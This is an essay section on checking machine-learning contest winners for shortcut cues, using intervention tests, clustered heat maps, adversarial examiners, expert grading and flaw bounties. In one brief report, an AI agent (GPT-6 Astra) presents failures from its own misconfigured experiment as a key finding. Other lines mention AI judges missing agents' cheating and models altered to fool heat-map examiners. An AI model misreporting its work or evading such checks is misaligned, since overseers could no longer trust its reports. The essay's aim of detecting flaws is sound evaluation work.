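The table shows how each check would probably have done on the documented cases. "Caught" means that researchers later ran the check, or something close to it, and exposed the flaw. "Missed" and "unclear" also mean that somebody ran the check. The other entries are reasoned judgments, because no results are known. The entries for filtering show whether it would have removed the cue.

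The first column looks better than it should because, in several cases, such as the stamped codes and the silences, researchers already suspected the cue when they chose the baseline. Filtering does poorly where nearly every example of a class has the cue. For instance, every human abstract in the SemEval data contained a double space, so there were none without the cue to keep. Edited examples would probably not have exposed the digital zeros in the 2017 recordings, because replaying a recording both changes its label and removes the zeros. None of the checks covers faults in scoring software.

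| Case | Simple baseline | Feature counts | Second source | Edited examples | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, photographer's tag | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unclear | Probably | Perhaps |
| KDD Cup 2008, patient numbers | Probably | Caught | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| RVL-CDIP, stamped codes | Caught | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| MultiNLI, wording of hypotheses | Caught | Probably | Missed | Probably | Perhaps |
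| Story Cloze, style of endings | Caught | Probably | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |
| ISIC, surroundings of the lesion | Caught | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| ASVspoof 2017, digital zeros | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Argument task, "not" and other words | Caught | Caught | Perhaps | Caught | Perhaps |
| ASVspoof 2019, length of silence | Caught | Probably | Caught | Perhaps | Unlikely |
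| SemEval 2024, line breaks and spaces | Caught | Caught | Probably | Perhaps | Unlikely |

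## Which checks of the winning systems would expose flaws before results are announced?

An organizer who has the contestants' programs, not just their answers, can rerun them on altered copies of the test set. In Kaggle's code competitions, for example, teams already submit code that Kaggle runs on hidden data. Such a contest could include this intervention test in its rules and announce the winners only after testing the leading systems.

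In the horse contest from the first section, the organizers could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the test set and erase the tag from every photo that has one.
2. Make a second copy and paste the tag into photos without horses.
3. Make a control copy with an unrelated edit of the same size, such as a gray patch, to see how much any edit disturbs the systems.
4. Run the ten leading systems on all three copies and compare the results with the original ones.

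Erasing the tags would lower system C's score from 82% to 70%, level with system A, and system B's from 70% to 50%. B and C would also report horses in photos that have none if the tag were pasted in.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turn the pasting test into a number, the spurious score. They add the cue to examples that lack it and that the system doesn't assign to the cue's class, then measure the share that the system now assigns to that class. They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every cue tested.

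They chose these limits to get clearly different models for an experiment, so a contest would need its own rule for the wide range in between. It could reasonably investigate any system whose score is more than 0.1 above its result on the control copy. The test needs enough photos that a high rate is unlikely to be due to luck. If a system's true rate of changing its answer is 10%, it will do so on more than 28 of 200 edited photos only about 3% of the time.

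By this standard, the speech detector that Chettri and colleagues tested in 2020 would have needed investigation, because adding a click made it accept at least 41% of the replays it had correctly rejected. The telephone key tones would have caused no concern, because removing them changed at most about 2% of its decisions.

The organizers should also check whether removing the cue changes the ranking of the top systems. When two systems are nearly tied, a weak cue can decide the winner even if both have low spurious scores.

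An intervention test requires a suspect, though. The PASCAL VOC organizers could not have erased a tag they hadn't noticed.

### Sorting the heat maps

Heat maps can suggest what to test, but nobody wants to look at thousands of them one by one. In their 2019 study of the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps into groups so that a person can look at a few examples from each. It works like this:

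1. Compute a heat map for every photo of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same size and shape.
3. Measure how similar the heat maps are to each other, and link each one to those most like it.
4. Divide them into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups.
5. Have a person look at the groups and work out what the system was responding to in each.

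The grouping method is called spectral clustering. Let *A* be the table of similarities between heat maps, and *D* a diagonal table with each heat map's total similarity to the others. The method calculates the eigenvalues of

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are six heat maps in two sets of three, and each is linked equally to the other two in its set and to nothing else. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, which pushes the small eigenvalues slightly above zero. A large jump in the list, called an eigengap, still indicates well-separated groups.

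For the Fisher vector model's horse photos, SpRAy found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the tag in upright photos
- detecting the tag in wide photos
- detecting hurdles and other signs of riding

The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking photos of different shapes to the same size put it in different places. The sorting was automatic, but a person still had to recognize the tag and know that it had nothing to do with horses.

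SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the deep neural network, which had seemed to rely on the horses themselves to classify horse pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so a program padded the borders of the others. In airplane photos the padding was mostly plain blue because the edges showed sky, and the network had learned to use that padding as a sign of an airplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, but in the SpRAy analysis the airplane class stood out because of its large eigengaps. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

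Checking the original photos before the contest could not have exposed this cue, since the padding was added only when the photos were prepared for the network. This is a good reason to examine the winning systems even if the data has passed every check.

### Larger datasets and borrowed models

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the 20 VOC classes by eye. If each class had four groups and a person spent ten minutes on each group, examining one system would take about 13 hours for VOC and about 670 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

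In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore had a program rank the classes for inspection. For each class, the program groups the heat maps in several ways and measures how cleanly the groups separate, using Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. The average of these measurements is the class's score, *τ*. A high *τ* means that the system treats some photos of the class very differently from the rest, possibly because of an artifact. A person then inspects the highest-scoring classes first. Anders and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, to a collection of faces and to the 2019 ISIC skin lesion data.

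A low *τ* does not rule out a flawed strategy for a class, however. If every horse photo had the same tag in the same place, the heat maps might form a single group, and nothing would stand out.

Anders and colleagues also describe two ways to repair a system. A team can add the tag to photos of other classes and continue training, so that the tag no longer predicts the class. This keeps the good pictures of horses that would be lost by deleting the tagged photos. Or the team can insert a step into the network that blocks the signal for the tag, which takes little or no retraining. A contest could give the leading teams a week to make such repairs before the final ranking.

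Many contestants now start from a model that someone else trained on a huge dataset without task-specific labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, show that a system can inherit a flaw from such a model. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical model of this kind, to build a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified all the X-rays from a large older collection, which contained no COVID-19 cases. But in a newer, more varied collection, it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the X-rays of patients without it.

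Researchers used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. They found that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by the writing on the images. CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with text, compared pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every picture in a truck-recognition test, the score of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

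Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the trucks themselves. But on pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people instead of the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough to make the match.

If ten finalists build on the same model, they may all have the same flaw, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

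The study also examined a simple program that finds manufacturing defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the pictures, the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied on fine-grained noise that the better method removed. An organizer could include such a change among the altered test copies without first suspecting a particular cue. Resizing, compressing or slightly cropping every picture takes little effort, and a system that performs much worse after a harmless change deserves a closer look.

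### Can heat maps reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Most of the successes so far come from researchers who develop these techniques. Adebayo and colleagues tested other explanation methods more skeptically. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, after adding one cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to a single class. They could then compare heat maps from models known to rely on a cue with those from models known not to.

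When the pictures contained the tag, heat maps of the flawed models highlighted it, but heat maps of the sound models often did too, even though adding the tag hardly ever changed those models' answers. An organizer who trusted the heat maps alone could wrongly accuse a winner whose model was sound. None of the four heat map methods reliably revealed when a model depended on the blurred background.

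The researchers also looked at heat maps for pictures without the cue, which may be all an examiner has if the cue is unknown. They concluded that these maps gave no useful warning, but their figures are less clear. On a scale where 1 means identical, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the flawed and sound models' heat maps, which is roughly weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but an examiner couldn't tell from the difference that the problem is a tag.

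They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for the flawed model:

| What people saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
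| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heat maps without a warning rated the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3. The heat maps seem to have made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the flawed model. Only people who had been warned and were shown the importance of named concepts, including the cue itself, clearly rejected it.

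*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. Its ratings of the methods also come from comparing models that rely on a cue with models that don't. That is useful for choosing a method before a contest, but an organizer examining a winner has no sound version of the same system to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues' result is a serious objection to having an examiner judge a system from a few heat maps, but a weaker one to SpRAy, which they did not test. A cue that has inflated a contest score must be present in the test data, so an examiner who sorts the heat maps of the whole test set will have some from examples that contain it. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse photos, enough for those photos to form their own groups. Even after sorting, a blurred background or the length of a silence would be harder to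 recognize.

Contestants could also learn to fool the examiners. Anders and colleagues cite research in which people altered a model so that its heat maps showed whatever they wanted while its answers stayed the same. Organizers should therefore use heat maps only to identify suspected flaws, and confirm them with intervention tests before changing a ranking.

### Outside examiners

People who did not build the systems can look for flaws without heat maps. CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has used independent assessors since the 1990s. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes have not been published but which laboratories have worked out or soon will. The assessors then study the predictions without knowing which team made them, and publish papers on what worked and what didn't.

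In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organizers worried about cheating, *Science* magazine reported at the time. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, asked for a prediction of a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to determine for ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so nobody could have leaked it. The prediction helped the laboratory make sense of its old X-ray data almost at once.

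Such a test protects very well against leakage. It reveals less about how a system works, since CASP's assessors mainly judge predicted shapes. But the assessors have the time and expertise to notice a surprising result, and investigating it can earn them a publication.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes Build It Break It, a contest meant to test whether language systems could handle language unlike their training data. "Builders" entered systems, and "breakers" competed to expose their weaknesses by writing pairs of closely matched sentences. A system was broken if it got one sentence right and the other wrong. For a system that judges film reviews, a pair might be "The plot is a delight" and "The plot is hardly a delight". A system that only looks for the word "delight" would judge both to be positive and get the second wrong.

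On Dynabench, a website Facebook launched in 2020, someone types an example, sees a model's answer, and tries again until the model makes a mistake. Other people check that the mistake is real. The examples then go into new test and training sets. *Adversarial NLI*, the three-round language test described earlier, used the same approach.

Getting the system's answer immediately is a big advantage, because a person who suspects that the word "not" changes the result can check in seconds. But people who are rewarded for finding mistakes may just write difficult examples, and a mistake on an obscure joke does not show that the system relies on a cue. It would help to reward examples that a child could answer, or small edits that reverse many of a system's answers. Examples written to fool one contestant's system should not count in the ranking unless examiners spend the same effort trying to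 fool its rivals.

### Experts grading real work

A useful check for AI agents is to ask people who do a job whether they would accept the system's work. The research group Epoch AI did this in November 2026 with tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

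In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 65%. GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index at the time, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its lead on the index therefore did not mean that it did better work in that round.

A grader's score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, and Epoch would still have rejected or revised it. There were only 11 tasks in October, so a few unusual results could move the average a lot. A gap between the two measures also doesn't prove that either model used a flawed strategy on the benchmarks, because the measures may test different skills.

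The graders' comments are more useful than the averages for finding flaws. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic grader that checked for a completed experiment and a clear conclusion might have accepted the work. Someone who runs such experiments would see the missing answers and suspect the setup.

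It is tempting to save money by having an AI model do the grading, but AI judges have missed cheating in agents' transcripts.

### What the checks would cost

The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, gives some idea of the price of expert judgment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the index's 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. A professional's finished project can serve as the standard for every system, but people at the Center for AI Safety still have to compare each new system's work with it.

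For a contest the size of PASCAL VOC, with ten finalists, the extra work might be:

| Check | Main costs | Can it find an unsuspected cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention test | Editing the test set, then 30 extra runs | No |
| Harmless changes, such as resizing | A few extra runs per system | Sometimes, but not which cue |
| Sorted heat maps | About 130 hours of looking at groups | Often, if it is visible |
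| People trying to fool the systems | Minutes per example, plus checking | Sometimes |
| Experts grading complete work | Hours per task and system | Sometimes |

(The heat map figure assumes 20 classes, four groups per class and ten minutes per group. The other entries are also rough judgments.)

Organizers could begin by making the harmless changes and sorting heat maps for only the top three systems, which would take about 40 hours. They would then run intervention tests on anything suspicious. This is far less work than the 2003 retrieval workshop required.

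A sponsor that wants to use the winning system has the best reason to pay to have it checked. In a contest with a $1 million prize, like Netflix's, 2% of the prize would buy 200 hours of checking at $100 an hour. Academic contests often have little money, but they could offer examiners a publication, as CASP does. A government agency that funds a campaign could pay for the checks as part of the evaluation. Contestants should not choose or pay the examiners, because the leading team would prefer a lenient one.

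### Would prizes for finding flaws help?

Checks would also change what contestants do before the deadline. In the two-team game described earlier, a team keeps the photographer's tag if *d* × *V*, the expected gain from winning more often, is larger than *g*, the value of a system that works elsewhere. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the organizers discover the tag and rank the systems on photos without it. The team then keeps the tag only if

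(1 − *q*) × *d* × *V* > *g*

In the example, *d* × *V* was 5 units and *g* was 2, so the organizers would need to catch the tag more than 60% of the time. If they disqualified any team that used the tag, 30% would be enough. But disqualification would punish teams whose systems had learned to use the tag without anyone knowing, so a corrected ranking is fairer.

A prize for reporting flaws could work even when the organizers' own checks are weak. If only one team knows about the tag, it can expect 10 units by keeping quiet and 7 if it reports the tag and the organizers remove it. A prize worth more than 3 units would make reporting the better choice. If the team believes that its rival uses the tag too, it can expect only 5 units by keeping quiet, so it would do better to report the tag even without a prize.

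This depends on the organizers removing the cue. If they only announced the cue, the rival could adopt it, and the prize would have to exceed 5 units. Teams would also need an incentive to search. Since a search costs 1 unit in the example, a team whose system already relies on the tag would need a prize of more than 4 units, even if it were sure to find something.

Outsiders would need less persuading to look for flaws because they have no ranking to lose. Software companies have long paid strangers to report security holes, and in 2021 Twitter offered $3,500 for the best demonstration of bias in the program it used to crop photos. Contest organizers could let outsiders run the leading systems for two weeks before the announcement. They should pay only for cues that pass an intervention test, because otherwise they would receive many heat maps that merely look suspicious.
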